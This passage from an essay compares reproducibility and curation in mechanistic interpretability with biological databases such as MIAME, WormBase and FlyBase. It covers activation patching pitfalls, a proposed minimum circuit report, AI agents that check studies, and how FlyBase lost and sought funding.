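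Later work has used both descriptions. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for any finite group, training drives each neuron in a simplified network towards a single representation. The network squares its signals instead of using ReLU. *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026) explains how the two descriptions relate. A network that follows only one vector can tell which coset a shuffle belongs to, while one that keeps the whole matrix can usually identify the shuffle itself.

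### How activation patching depends on the comparison

Researchers can't check every possible input to a language model, so they often look for circuits by activation patching. They run the model on a clean prompt and save its activations. They then run it on a corrupted prompt, which differs in some important way, but give one part *k* the activation it had on the clean prompt. If this moves the output back towards the clean answer, they take it as evidence that the part matters. The effect is

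$$\Delta(k)=F\big(M(x_{\text{corr}};\,a_k\leftarrow a_k^{\text{clean}})\big)-F\big(M(x_{\text{corr}})\big)$$

where *M* is the model, $x_{\text{corr}}$ the corrupted prompt, $a_k$ the activation of part *k*, and *F* a measure of how strongly the model prefers the clean answer.

Suppose the clean prompt is "The capital of France is". Part A represents the country and part B represents the kind of fact that the sentence asks for. *F* is the score of "Paris" minus the score of the corrupted prompt's own answer, which is "Rome" or "euro". With invented numbers, the results might be:

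| Corrupted prompt | *F* with nothing restored | *F* with A restored | *F* with B restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The capital of Italy is" | −4 | 3 | −4 |
| "The currency of France is" | −5 | −5 | 2 |

A researcher who uses the Italian prompt finds that only part A matters, while one who uses the currency prompt finds that only part B matters. Both measured correctly, because patching can only detect parts whose activations differ between the two prompts it compares. But if they report only that they looked for "the circuit for capital cities", readers will think the results conflict.

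The choice of *F* can also change the ranking. Suppose two researchers both use the Italian prompt, and the model assigns probability to only three answers.

| Part restored | Score of "Paris" | Score of "Rome" | Score of "Milan" | "Paris" minus "Rome" | Probability of "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4 | 3 | −4 | 1% |
| C | 2 | 4 | 3 | −2 | 9% |
| D | 0 | 1 | 3 | −1 | 4% |

Part D has a larger effect than part C on the difference between the scores for "Paris" and "Rome" (3 against 2), but part C raises the probability of "Paris" more (about 8 percentage points against 3). The measures disagree because part D mostly suppresses "Rome", which helps "Milan" as much as "Paris", and the difference in scores leaves out "Milan".

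Lan and colleagues warn that both choices cause problems in practice, and that some corrupted prompts produce activations unlike any the model normally has. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adds that a large effect doesn't establish what a part does. In zebra finches, suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts singing at once, but birds that lose the region permanently soon recover. The sudden change had disturbed other regions too. In language models, later parts can also partly make up for an attention head that researchers have switched off.

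### Minimum standards for microarrays

Biologists had a similar problem with microarrays, glass slides or chips that measure the activity of thousands of genes at once. The results depend on how the laboratory prepared the sample, which chip it used and how it processed the readings, and early papers often left some of this out. In 2001 Alvis Brazma and colleagues published a standard called Minimum Information About a Microarray Experiment, or MIAME. It covers six kinds of information:

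- the raw readings from each chip
- the processed data behind the paper's conclusions
- a description of each sample and the conditions that the experiment compared
- the design of the experiment, including which data file belongs to which sample
- the gene or DNA sequence that each spot on the chip detects
- the laboratory and data-processing methods

MIAME specifies what researchers must report but not how they should do the experiment. Several journals, including *Nature* and its sister titles, soon required researchers to follow it and deposit their data in a public archive in order to publish. The archive gave each dataset an accession number, which editors could ask for before publishing a paper.

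In 2009 John Ioannidis and colleagues checked how well this had worked. Two teams of analysts tried to reproduce one table or figure from each of 18 microarray papers that *Nature Genetics* had published in 2005 and 2006. They reproduced two in principle and six partly or with discrepancies. They couldn't reproduce the other ten, mainly because the data weren't available. Most discrepancies arose because the papers didn't fully describe the data or how the researchers had processed them.

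The sample is small and includes no papers from before MIAME for comparison, so it doesn't establish whether the standard helped. But MIAME already required most of the missing items. The weakness was in enforcement, because it is much easier for an editor to confirm that an accession number exists than to check that the files behind it are complete.

### Pathways as linked annotations

MIAME covers measurements, but biologists also need a standard way to record what they conclude about how genes work together. A list of ordinary Gene Ontology annotations doesn't show which gene acts on which. Curators can now join annotations into a Gene Ontology causal activity model (GO-CAM). Each unit records what a gene's product does, where in the cell it does it and which larger process it belongs to. Arrows between units show the kind of effect, such as activation or inhibition, and each statement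 has its own evidence.

The worm gene *daf-2* is an example. It encodes a cell-surface receptor that responds to insulin-like signals. When active, the receptor switches on the enzyme AGE-1, which leads to the activation of another enzyme, AKT-1. AKT-1 then inhibits DAF-16, a protein that turns on many other genes. If new experiments cast doubt on one of these steps, curators can correct it and keep the rest.

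A record of a language-model circuit could use the same structure. For the invented example above, it would show that part A represents the country, works at the word "France" in a certain layer, takes part in recalling capital cities, and raises the activity of a named later part. Each arrow would link to the patching experiment that supports it. An attribution graph also has arrows, but they describe only one prompt.

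### Formats, comparisons and replications

Neuronpedia's file format for attribution graphs is the closest thing interpretability has to a reporting standard. Lin based it on Anthropic's original files, with one specification for the graph and another for the details of its features. Researchers can upload graphs from any software that follows the format. Goodfire has contributed a graph for GPT-2 Small, and EleutherAI has contributed one for another small model. A common format also lets outsiders write tools that work on everybody's graphs. Lin and colleagues describe a tool by Michael Kenney, a physical scientist, that uses a technique from systems biology to search any compatible graph for small recurring patterns of connections.

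A graph can pass Neuronpedia's validator even if its features have misleading labels or nobody has tested its arrows. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes the graphs as only partly revealing the steps a model takes.

In August 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind published a joint comparison of circuit methods, announced in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025). The comparison's introduction, by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, compares interpretability to biology and treats attribution graphs as a source of hypotheses to test by experiment. Several groups had independently rebuilt Anthropic's method and reproduced many of its findings, mostly on smaller models with simpler behaviour.

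The comparison showed that a method can look better on one measure and worse on another. Transcoders with an extra direct connection from input to output reconstructed GPT-2's activations more accurately, but this generally didn't improve the replacement score, which measures how much of the computation a graph captures. In another test, extra training brought the output of a model running on transcoders closer to the original's, but the replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705. A paper that reports only one of these measures could mislead readers about which method is better.

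Lindsey and colleagues also describe a disagreement like the one about shuffles. Other researchers had found evidence that language models add numbers using rotations, much like the clock example. Attribution graphs for the same task show something closer to a lookup table, with separate features for different combinations of inputs. The graphs could easily miss a rule that applies to all sums, because each graph covers only one sum, such as 57 + 39, and the transcoders used to build it don't have to preserve the geometry of the model's activations.

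Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* re-examined a circuit that other researchers had described in 2023. The circuit helps GPT-2 Small choose a later year when it completes a sentence about when something ended. Circuit tracing, the newer method, found relevant features, including some for odd and even numbers, but its account of the mechanism differed in places from the original.

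The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark compares methods on four shared tasks. One track tests how well methods locate the parts and connections that matter most for a task. Attribution methods and methods that learn which parts to mask did best. The other track tests how well methods find where a model represents a particular variable. Supervised methods did best there, and SAE features were no better than the ordinary dimensions of the activations. These results can help a researcher choose a method, but they don't establish whether a particular published circuit is correct.

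Zach Goldfine's MechInterp-Replication, which Lin and colleagues announced in April 2026, is meant to make studies easier to repeat on other models. A user tells a coding agent which paper and model to use, and the software guides the agent towards a standard set of tables, figures and checks. Goldfine's first draft replication repeated a study of emotion concepts by Anthropic researchers, using six open models with one to nine billion parameters. Lin and colleagues still want to see such replications compared with ones done by hand. Rewriting an experiment from its description is slower than rerunning the original code but more likely to expose bugs.

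Lan and colleagues propose a website where researchers would post replications, failed experiments and criticisms that are too small for a paper. Users would debate guidelines, and software would record which claims depend on which assumptions. If somebody refuted an assumption, the site would warn people following the claims that relied on it. The shuffling dispute took two more papers to sort out, and a site like this might have brought the evidence together sooner. But the proposal is untested, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that it depends on users they don't yet have.

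### What counts as the same circuit

Even with complete reports, researchers need to decide what makes two circuits the same. A paper might say that the third attention head in layer 5 copies a name from earlier in the sentence. The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so a second model could have an identical mechanism in the seventh head.

In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) suggests five ways circuits can correspond. They may do the same job, appear at the same stage of training, occupy similar layers, connect to other parts in the same way, or have similar weights. He tested two of these on attention heads that attend to the previous token, using nine training runs of each of four Pythia models. These heads consistently appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly two billion tokens, but their positions varied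 considerably more than their timing.

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) found something similar for whole circuits in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. As training continued, different heads sometimes took over a function, but the overall algorithm stayed the same. A report that lists only head numbers would make the later circuit look like a different one.

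Researchers can also describe the same circuit in different units. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that circuits made of neurons can be as sparse as those made of SAE features. On a subject-verb agreement test, about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour. A circuit of 100 neurons and one of 30 features might describe the same mechanism, so readers can't compare their sizes without knowing the units.

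### Looking for circuits where there are none

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time found parts of its brain that seemed to respond. The scanner had measured so many points that some matched the photographs by chance, and the analysis hadn't corrected for this. If researchers test 1,000 unrelated measurements and accept any result with a one-in-twenty chance of arising by accident, they should expect about 50 false discoveries.

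*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a harder form of the same problem. It applies two common methods to an untrained language model with random weights, and both find apparent signs that the model represents whether a film review is positive. A standard correction would remove the weak correlations that one method finds. It wouldn't help with the other, which trains a simple classifier on the model's activations, because even a random network passes on some information about the words it receives.

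Researchers can check how much a result depends on a mechanism by running the same analysis on a null model, a network that lacks that mechanism. Suppose a classifier identifies positive reviews 80% of the time from a trained model's activations and 72% of the time from those of a model with random weights. Compared with guessing, training seems to add 30 percentage points, but compared with the random model it adds only 8. For narrower questions, researchers can randomise a single layer to find out whether the result depends on what that layer learned, or use a partly trained copy to find out when the mechanism appeared.

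Wu and colleagues' experiment on addition modulo 53 worked in much the same way. They needed a network that performed well but couldn't use cosets. A network with random weights would have been less useful because it can't do the addition accurately.

A circuit that passes such a test may still not be the only correct explanation. If a model has two routes to the same answer and either is enough, removing just one has little effect, so a researcher who tests them separately might conclude that neither matters. Another researcher, looking for a set of parts that can produce the answer, could find either route and call it the circuit. Removing both routes together can reveal the redundancy, but the number of combinations to test grows quickly with the size of the circuit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites exhaustive searches of very small networks that found many incompatible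 explanations of the same behaviour.

Researchers rarely discuss the assumptions that would rule out other explanations. In 2026, Lin and Liu examined ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section on these assumptions. They chose the papers deliberately, so the result doesn't give a rate for the whole field.

### A minimum report for a circuit

Interpretability researchers haven't agreed on an equivalent of MIAME. The following list is a proposal, and each item would have prevented or exposed a problem described above.

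| What to report | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| The behaviour, the proposed explanation, and a test that a named rival explanation would fail | The coset tests gave the same results in a network that couldn't use cosets |
| The exact model, and every clean and corrupted prompt | Changing the corrupted prompt made a different part seem important |
| The units, such as heads, neurons or features, and the exact dictionary if there is one | Circuits in different units can differ in size and appearance |
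| The measure of success, and results on at least one other measure | Score differences and probabilities can rank the same parts differently |
| The number of prompts, and the full graph as well as the simplified one | A graph for 57 + 39 may not reveal how the model adds in general |
| What each part does, as well as its position | Different heads can take over the same job during training |
| The same analysis on a suitable null model | Some methods find explanations in random networks |
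| Tests for backup routes, including removing parts together | A model may have several routes to one answer |
| The number of networks tried, and how many didn't fit | Wu and colleagues could explain only about half of theirs |
| Data and code in a public archive, after somebody else has run them | Missing data prevented most of the failed microarray checks from succeeding |

Most of these items would take little time to report, but the null model and the tests for backup routes need extra computing, which could be expensive for a large model. A researcher who can't afford them could say so, and readers would know which possibilities the study hasn't ruled out.

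A common objection is that checklists create false confidence. Lan and colleagues warn of a "false sense of rigor" when a study passes one, and Hu and colleagues don't want their principles treated as a fixed checklist. Stander and colleagues' paper would satisfy much of the list above. They published their code, trained 128 networks on the five-card task, reported both accuracy and loss, and tested their explanation by intervening on the networks, but the explanation was still incomplete. The item about rival explanations would have helped only if somebody had thought of a good rival and a network to test it on.

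Researchers may also choose an easy null model just to meet the reporting requirement. A journal could reduce this risk by labeling complete reports "complete" rather than "verified". It could also occasionally follow Ioannidis and colleagues by having two analysts who hadn't worked on a paper each try to reproduce one of its figures from the report alone, and publish the result alongside the paper.

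## Finding curators and getting researchers to contribute

Complete reports are of little use to other researchers until someone finds them, reads them and enters the results where others can search for them. In biology, curators do this. They can't keep up with the literature on their own, so they ask authors to help, with mixed success. Interpretability has very few curators. Neuronpedia once recruited volunteers through a game, and language models now write most of its labels.

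### One paper's route into WormBase

The 2026 paper on starvation and the worm's germ line, which lists the strain CB1370 among its materials, is typical of the papers WormBase handles. *WormBase 2024* (Sternberg, Van Auken and colleagues, 2024) describes the route such a paper takes.

Every day, WormBase searches PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, for the word "elegans". Other species share the name, including a fungus, *Cunninghamella elegans*, so a curator picks out the relevant papers. WormBase then tries to get the full text of each one.

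Software looks for the names of genes, alleles and strains, and estimates which of 15 types of data the paper contains, such as genetic interactions or the parts of the body where a gene is active. It also tries to ignore genes that the authors used only as markers. One way to do this is to give each name a score that is high if the name is common in this paper but rare in others:

$$\text{score}=n\,\log_{10}\frac{N}{m}$$

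Here *n* is the number of times the paper mentions the gene, *N* is the number of papers in the collection, and *m* is the number that mention the gene. Suppose a paper in a collection of 40,000 mentions two genes ten times each. A popular marker that appears in 4,000 of the papers scores 10, while a gene that appears in only 40 scores 30. The software would keep the rarer gene and might drop the marker.

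WormBase shows these results to the paper's authors on a web form called ACKnowledge, where they can correct mistakes and add details. Curators use the software's estimates to decide which papers to read first. If a paper reported that a mutant had fewer dividing germ cells than normal worms, a curator would attach a term from the worm phenotype vocabulary to the allele and cite the paper. A finding about what the gene does might also get a Gene Ontology term and an evidence code.

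Users see the new entries in the next release. WormBase's releases took a long time to build, which also delayed corrections. WormBase is now moving to a database shared with other model-organism projects, where curators' changes should reach the website sooner. The new system will also record whether a person or a program assigned each tag to a paper.

### Why curators need help

Most curators are trained biologists, which is probably one reason researchers trust them. Another is that every entry cites its source, so a sceptical user can check it. Worm researchers also deal with curators directly when they need a name for a gene. They have named about 180 genes a year over the past decade. Curators tell them if a name is already taken, and sometimes change an old one if enough people ask, as when *daf-21* became *hsp-90*.

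Curators also have to revise old entries. FlyBase has more than 130,000 Gene Ontology annotations, and Öztürk-Çolak and colleagues explain that its curators often review them one topic at a time. One review covered all 262 genes for microRNAs, short RNAs that silence other genes. Over two years, the annotation coverage of these genes rose from 33% to 46%.

New papers arrive faster than curators can read them. *WormBase 2017* (Lee, Howe and colleagues, 2017) reported that, for each type of data, researchers published about 250 papers a year and curators handled about 120. The backlog for each type therefore grew by about 130 papers a year, and funding has fallen since then.

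WormBase emailed authors 2,282 requests for details of mutants' abnormalities, one per paper, and received data for 362 of those papers, or 16%. Contributors also sent data for papers that WormBase hadn't asked about. By August 2017, 325 people had supplied 3,337 annotations from 484 papers, about seven per paper.

The ACKnowledge form has done better, with a response rate that rose from 20% in 2019 to 31% in 2023. Much of the difference from the earlier 16% may be because correcting a form that software has already filled in is easier than describing a mutant from scratch. WormBase also started giving prizes to top contributors, and it names contributors on its pages. It improved the form and the incentives over the same period, so it isn't clear from the figures which mattered more. FlyBase has a similar form for authors, called Fast-Track Your Paper.

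Even at a 31% response rate, most requests go unanswered. A journal can put more pressure on authors than a database can, because ignoring a journal's requirement may delay publication. *Plant Physiology*, for example, required authors to submit their data to the *Arabidopsis* database. The journal then has to check the submissions, or authors may send incomplete data, as many did with microarrays.

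### Sharing flies and sharing bad news

Early fly researchers shared a great deal without forms or mandates. Bilder and Irvine summarise the historian Robert Kohler's account, in which Morgan's laboratory made it customary to give away the materials behind published work, make tools for everyone, and talk openly even with competitors. Kohler considers this partly a moral code and partly "enlightened self-interest", because each discovery about flies made flies more useful to everyone who worked on them.

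Self-interest is a weaker motive for small chores. Fly researchers often use RNA interference to reduce a gene's activity, but perhaps 15% of the available RNA interference constructs don't work. The RSVP website lets researchers report how well each one performed. Bilder and Irvine say that greater participation would save fly researchers a good deal of time. But a researcher who discovers that a construct fails has already lost the time, so reporting it helps only other people.

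One solution is to make the report count as a publication. WormBase helped launch *Micropublication:biology*, which publishes single results, including negative ones that authors would otherwise leave unpublished. Authors fill in a template that uses WormBase's names and data standards, and reviewers check that the report is clear and that others could repeat the experiment. Each article gets a permanent identifier, so other papers can cite it, and the data go into WormBase with little extra work. WormBase used to record such results as "personal communications", which gave authors much less credit.

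Researchers had even less reason to help with vocabularies. Curators did most of that work, including rewriting "gametogenesis", as described earlier. An experimentalist who spent a week on a definition would get no paper from it and might never learn who used the term. Many experimentalists also know little about how the databases work. Milnes and Srivastava write in *Model Organism Databases are more than just repositories* (2024) that experimental biologists use databases almost daily but rarely see how curators make them. Milnes and Srivastava want database building to become part of scientific training and a possible career.

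The cost of this division of labour is that curators have to guess which distinctions matter to people at the bench.

### From a game to 1.3 million explanations

Neuronpedia's first attempt at community curation was a role-playing game with leaderboards and an item shop. Players looked at text that activated a neuron and wrote an explanation, which a language model scored. Lin hoped to use the best answers to train models to explain neurons accurately. Players submitted more than 10,000 explanations, and half of them scored higher than GPT-4's.

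This shows that people will label neurons if the task is fun, and that their labels could compete with those from the best language model of 2023. But the scores came from automated tests, which can miss many mistakes in a label, so they don't show that the players understood the neurons better. If players chose which neurons to explain, they may also have picked easier ones.

Lin dropped the game in early 2024 because it served only one research question, and he wanted Neuronpedia to help more researchers. Volunteers would soon have faced much stronger competition from automated descriptions anyway. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (October 2024), Choi, Huang and colleagues released descriptions of every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, written by a language model small enough to run cheaply. On automated measures, the descriptions were about as good as a human expert's.

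It is unclear who or what wrote the 1.3 million "community explanations" that Neuronpedia announced in November 2026. The word "community" doesn't necessarily mean that outside volunteers wrote them, because Neuronpedia's home page classes the neurons released alongside them as a "community" release and lists Neuronpedia itself as the source.

People probably didn't write most of the explanations by hand. There are about 130 times as many as the game collected, and writing them at one minute each would take nearly 21,700 hours, or about 12 years of full-time work. Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits*, a page about one of the site's labelling methods, shows a language model's name beside each recent label. If the new explanations are mostly machine-written too, the total reflects available computing power much more than researchers' willingness to contribute.

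Other new catalogues also depend on language models. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to describe neurons, and Goodfire has published an atlas of neurons alongside the paper. The *Neuron Persona Library* covers all 442,368 neurons of one type in Qwen3-8B. For each neuron, the model was asked "Who are you?" once with the neuron strengthened and once with it weakened. With one neuron strengthened, the model answered that it was a smallpox virus. Claude Haiku sorted and described the replies, and according to the site, no human has checked these labels.

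That warning is useful, and so is the site's note that 536 of 580 clear examples reproduced when the site's makers reran them in three different batch arrangements. But a user who downloads the labels into another database could easily lose both unless each record includes them.

### Credit for interpretability work

Interpretability researchers already have informal ways of sharing small results. Anthropic's team posts updates about ideas that are still developing or too minor for a paper. In a *Circuits Updates* post, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) announced an improved version of the Jacobian lens and linked to the code and a demonstration. In the introduction, the team asks readers to treat the results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. The worm and fly newsletters served a similar purpose, but anyone in those fields could send in a note, while Anthropic's updates come from its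 own team and collaborators.

A micropublication for interpretability could report that a feature's label failed on a certain kind of text, or that a circuit didn't appear in a second model. If it had a permanent identifier, a database could link it to the record for that feature or circuit, and the author could cite it in a job application. Someone would still have to review it, but checking one result takes much less time than checking a full paper.

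Conference reviewers have little time for this kind of checking. Submissions to NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, rose from 1,420 in 2013 to 21,575 in 2025. Reviewers often can't run a paper's code, so they have to rely on the authors' description. NeurIPS has a track for datasets and benchmarks where the creators of a catalogue can publish a paper about it, but keeping the catalogue correct for the next five years is less likely to produce another paper.

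Some maintenance earns a publication. Chanin's audit of SAEBench became a paper because he found problems with widely used measures. But correcting 200 labels or repairing a download link would probably earn no more than thanks. Neuronpedia may credit contributors by their public usernames, but its suggested citation for the whole site names only Lin. WormBase credits contributors on the pages about their papers and on their own pages, where colleagues and employers are more likely to see the credit.

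University laboratories and companies have different reasons to neglect upkeep. A doctoral student needs papers and may leave after a few years. A company can pay somebody to maintain a catalogue indefinitely, but only if it considers the catalogue more useful than that person's other possible work. Anthropic's recent shift towards nearer-term safety work suggests that a general reference for outsiders would struggle to compete for staff time. Both laboratories and companies have good reasons to release new catalogues, which attract users and attention, so a shortage of maintainers is more likely than a shortage of releases.

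Neuronpedia invited another kind of contribution in April 2026 with Interpretability Explorer, a map of papers, tools, datasets and replications that users can extend. Lin and colleagues said people kept asking them which tools were new and whether anyone had replicated a particular paper. Editors were still filling in the map at launch, and its page still had a beta label months later.

Adding an item takes only a few clicks, so the Explorer may attract more help than a detailed form would. But it is closer to a shared bibliography than to WormBase, because it leaves out the slow part of curation, which is extracting the claims from each paper. A user can learn that a replication exists but has to read it to find out which claims held up.

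### Letting AI do the checking

People read slowly, and there is a lot to read. Wang and colleagues' database alone covers about 13,000 papers and blog posts. In a recent experiment, people took an average of 2.2 hours to check one interpretability study. At that rate, checking all 13,000 items would take about 16 years of full-time work.

That experiment comes from *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026), which presents MechEvalAgent, a group of AI agents that run a study's code as well as reading its report. One agent repeats the experiments without seeing the report, so it can't copy the published results, and another compares the two sets of results. Other agents check whether the conclusions follow from the evidence and whether the findings hold for a new model or new data.

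Bai and colleagues tried the system on 30 studies. AI agents produced 20 of them, ten by trying to replicate known papers and ten by investigating open questions, and people wrote the rest. A human expert assessed each study with the same yes-or-no checklist that the agents used.

The agents and experts agreed on more than 80% of the answers. The agents found 67 of the 87 problems the experts had found, plus 51 the experts had missed. In one study, the reported score for how well a circuit matched the model's behaviour was 0.66, but repeated runs gave 0.72. The original had used only some of the examples. A reader couldn't have discovered this discrepancy from the report. When the agents could read the code but not run it, or could read only the report, their agreement with the experts fell to about 45% on average.

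The 80% figure needs some context, because two assessors often agree by chance on a checklist where most answers are "pass". About 27.3% of the consistency checks failed. If two assessors each failed that share of items at random, they would still agree on

$$0.727^2+0.273^2\approx 0.60$$

or 60% of them. Agreement of 80% is well above that, but it closes only half of the gap between chance and perfect agreement.

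The comparison also favours the agents because Bai and colleagues ran the system three times and counted a problem if any run reported it, while each study had only one human assessor. Three runs should find more real problems than one, but also more false ones. The experts rated the agents' assessments above 4.7 out of 5 on average, but all three co-wrote the paper. With one expert per study, we also can't tell how often two people would have agreed. Gene Ontology curators, for example, often chose different terms for the same paper.

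Even so, this is good evidence that AI can take over much of the routine checking. A database could run such a system on every submission and have people review just the failures and a random sample of the passes. The sample matters because the agents missed 20 of the problems that people found, nearly a quarter, and a curator who saw only the failures would never learn about them.

### An entry for a belief head

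Mechanist, the automated research system that Wang and colleagues built around their database, comes closer to replacing the curator. It retrieves earlier findings, proposes a hypothesis, runs experiments and checks the results. Without the database, its hypotheses became less varied as it produced more of them, so the database seems to do more than help it find papers.

Wang and colleagues tested Mechanist's experimental skill by having it reproduce 16 papers. Human experts and a language model judged the results, and Mechanist did better than Claude Code and an earlier AI research system. This supports using Mechanist to check a paper's experiments. The test is weaker evidence about curation, because 16 papers is a small sample and a curator also has to record findings in terms that suit thousands of other papers.

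One of Mechanist's own findings shows the difference. Suppose a model knows that the 2026 World Cup final is in New Jersey, and a user tells it that James thinks the final is in Los Angeles. The model should answer "New Jersey" if the user asks where the final is, and "Los Angeles" if the user asks what James believes. Mechanist looked for the attention heads that help Pythia-1B keep these apart. A curator might enter one of its results like this:

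| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Pythia-1B |
| Part | Attention head 1 in layer 4 |
| Proposed role | Helps the model report what another person believes |
| Effect of switching it off | Accuracy on questions about that person's belief fell from 0.86 to 0.34 |
| Comparison | Accuracy on questions about the real fact remained at 0.71 |

A language model could fill in most of this table from the paper, but naming the two abilities is difficult. Wang and colleagues call the question about what James thinks "attributed belief", which is clear enough. They call the question about the real location "personal belief", meaning the model's own view after it has heard James's. Someone searching a database for "personal belief" might reasonably expect findings about James. Software that copied the paper's terms would create the same kind of confusion that "gametogenesis" once did.

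A good language model might notice the ambiguity and suggest a better name, but the choice affects how several groups of researchers will find each other's work, and some of them will object. They are more likely to accept the decision from somebody who knows the field, explains the reasons and can change the entry later. Wang and colleagues also leave it to people to set the system's goals and success criteria. A database's editors would have to make similar decisions about which claims to include and how much evidence to require.

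Editors would also have to decide how to treat findings that AI systems produce. Mechanist adds its validated discoveries to the database and uses them to form new hypotheses. A separate agent verifies the results and a model from another company reviews them, which should catch many errors. But later hypotheses could still build on an error that got through, much as the wrong name for an enzyme spread through protein databases. Editors could reduce this risk by giving machine-made findings their own evidence code and requiring independent support before other entries rely on them.

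People can check machine-written labels by sampling. If curators examined 1,000 of Neuronpedia's 1.3 million community explanations, chosen at random, they could estimate the share that were wrong to within about three percentage points. At ten minutes each, that would take one person about a month. To find wrong labels outside the sample, curators would also need reports from users, and could start by checking the features people look up most often.

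## Paying for upkeep

A catalogue needs paid staff to check labels, answer users and repair links for as long as it is in use, but research grants typically last three to five years. FlyBase relied on one repeatedly renewed grant for more than thirty years, and lost much of its staff within months of losing that grant. Interpretability catalogues are newer and easier to copy, but some have just as few sources of money.

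### How FlyBase lost its grant

The US National Human Genome Research Institute has funded FlyBase since 1992 through grants to Harvard University. The Transmitter's *Fly database secures funding for another year, but future remains in flux* reports that the institute renewed the latest grant in April 2024, extending it to January 2029. Harvard shared the money with teams at Indiana University, the University of New Mexico and the University of Cambridge. The grant supplied about 90% of FlyBase's funding and paid for the website, its server and about 16 salaries, according to The Transmitter's *FlyBase funding squashed amid Harvard grant terminations*.

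In May 2025 the US government cancelled the grant along with billions of dollars of Harvard's other federal funding, alleging that the university had failed to confront antisemitism and racial discrimination. Norbert Perrimon, the Harvard geneticist in charge of the grant, said FlyBase was in trouble only because its money came through Harvard. The teams at the other universities lost their shares too. FlyBase had begun collecting voluntary user fees a few years earlier, but it had reported them as income on the grant, so the cancellation froze those as well.

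Harvard paid the staff for a few months and then refused a request for more. The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Funding Cuts Endanger the Massive Fruit Fly Database* reports that the university's emergency programme covered only senior and tenure-track members of one faculty, and Perrimon's main appointment was in another. Eight Harvard employees, four of them full-time, lost their jobs, and the New Mexico team lost its curator.

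The other two teams found emergency money. In a letter to users, FlyBase said that European fly laboratories, the Wellcome Trust (a British medical charity) and the University of Cambridge had given the Cambridge team enough for one to two years. The Indiana team had enough for one year, from a professor's reserve funds and a federal supplement to the Bloomington stock centre. The US teams also raised about $150,000. In October, after a gift from The Navigation Fund and two individual donors, FlyBase (2025) announced that it could operate for another year, but six long-serving staff had already left.

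A federal judge ruled in September 2025 that the cancellation of Harvard's funding was unconstitutional, and most of the university's money soon came back, but FlyBase's took longer. By March 2026 the genome institute had restored the grant for the US teams but not for Cambridge, according to Virtual Fly Brain's *FlyBase Funding* (2026). The Cambridge curators had been doing most of the new curation, so FlyBase could keep its website running but had no secure way to keep it up to date. It now asks fly laboratories everywhere for $250 a year per researcher, and warns that without this money the database will no longer be updated.

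Other databases would be harmed too. Virtual Fly Brain, which covers the fly's nervous system, gets its records of genes, alleles and stocks from FlyBase and would stop receiving new ones from it.

### How many fly researchers would have to pay

At $250 each, the number of contributors needed to replace a grant of $2 million a year is

$$\frac{2{,}000{,}000}{250}=8{,}000$$

Öztürk-Çolak and colleagues counted over 1,900 fly laboratories on FlyBase's list, so each laboratory would have to pay roughly $1,050 a year, which is the fee for about four people. Most laboratories could probably afford that, but many won't pay. Only 31% of authors fill in WormBase's form, which takes time but no money. If 31% of the laboratories contributed, each would have to pay about $3,400, the fee for 13 or 14 researchers.

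These figures cover different things, so the comparison needs some care.

| Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|
| About $2 million a year | The whole former grant, including the website and staff in two countries |
| $250 a year | The suggested contribution per fly researcher, for core curation at Cambridge only |
| More than 1,900 | Fly laboratories on FlyBase's list, whatever their size |
| About $150,000 | Donations to the US teams by autumn 2025, during a well-publicised emergency |

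FlyBase is therefore trying to raise much less than $2 million. The University of Cambridge's *Drosophila Genetic Database*, a fundraising page, says that the old grant paid five literature curators there. If we divide the grant equally among its 16 or so employees, each costs $125,000, and five cost $625,000. That would take 2,500 contributors, or between one and two per laboratory. (The estimate is rough, because the $125,000 includes a share of the server and some employees worked part-time.)

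By the same measure, the $150,000 the US teams raised equals 600 contributions. An annual request may raise less than an emergency appeal, since people who gave once to prevent a closure may not want to give every year. It may also raise more, because a laboratory can plan for a regular bill. FlyBase can now issue invoices, which helps laboratories whose grants don't allow donations.

### Ways to pay for a biological database

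Databases have tried several other arrangements, and each leaves somebody out or depends on somebody's continued goodwill.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who is shut out | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central grant | A government agency | No users | The agency cuts its budget, or politicians intervene |
| Merger of several databases | Usually the same agency | No users, though some may lose specialised features | All the databases depend on one decision |
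| Subscription | Libraries, governments and companies | Non-subscribers who need recent data | A small community can't raise enough |
| Fee scaled to the laboratory | Research groups | Groups without money or permission to pay | Grants have no budget for the fee |
| Voluntary contribution | Willing users | Nobody | Too many people leave it to others |
| European grant | EU taxpayers | No users, but many databases get nothing | The programme ends or its priorities change |

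Central grants were under pressure long before 2025. In 2016 the genome institute was spending $17.6 million a year on the yeast, fly, worm, zebrafish and mouse databases. It planned to gradually cut this by 30–40%, or about $5–7 million, according to Nature News' *Funding for model-organism databases in trouble* (2016). Scientists funded by many other parts of the National Institutes of Health also used the databases, and the genome institute didn't want to pay the whole bill. Its director, Eric Green, had said "we're not a good long-term home", according to the Genetics Society of America.

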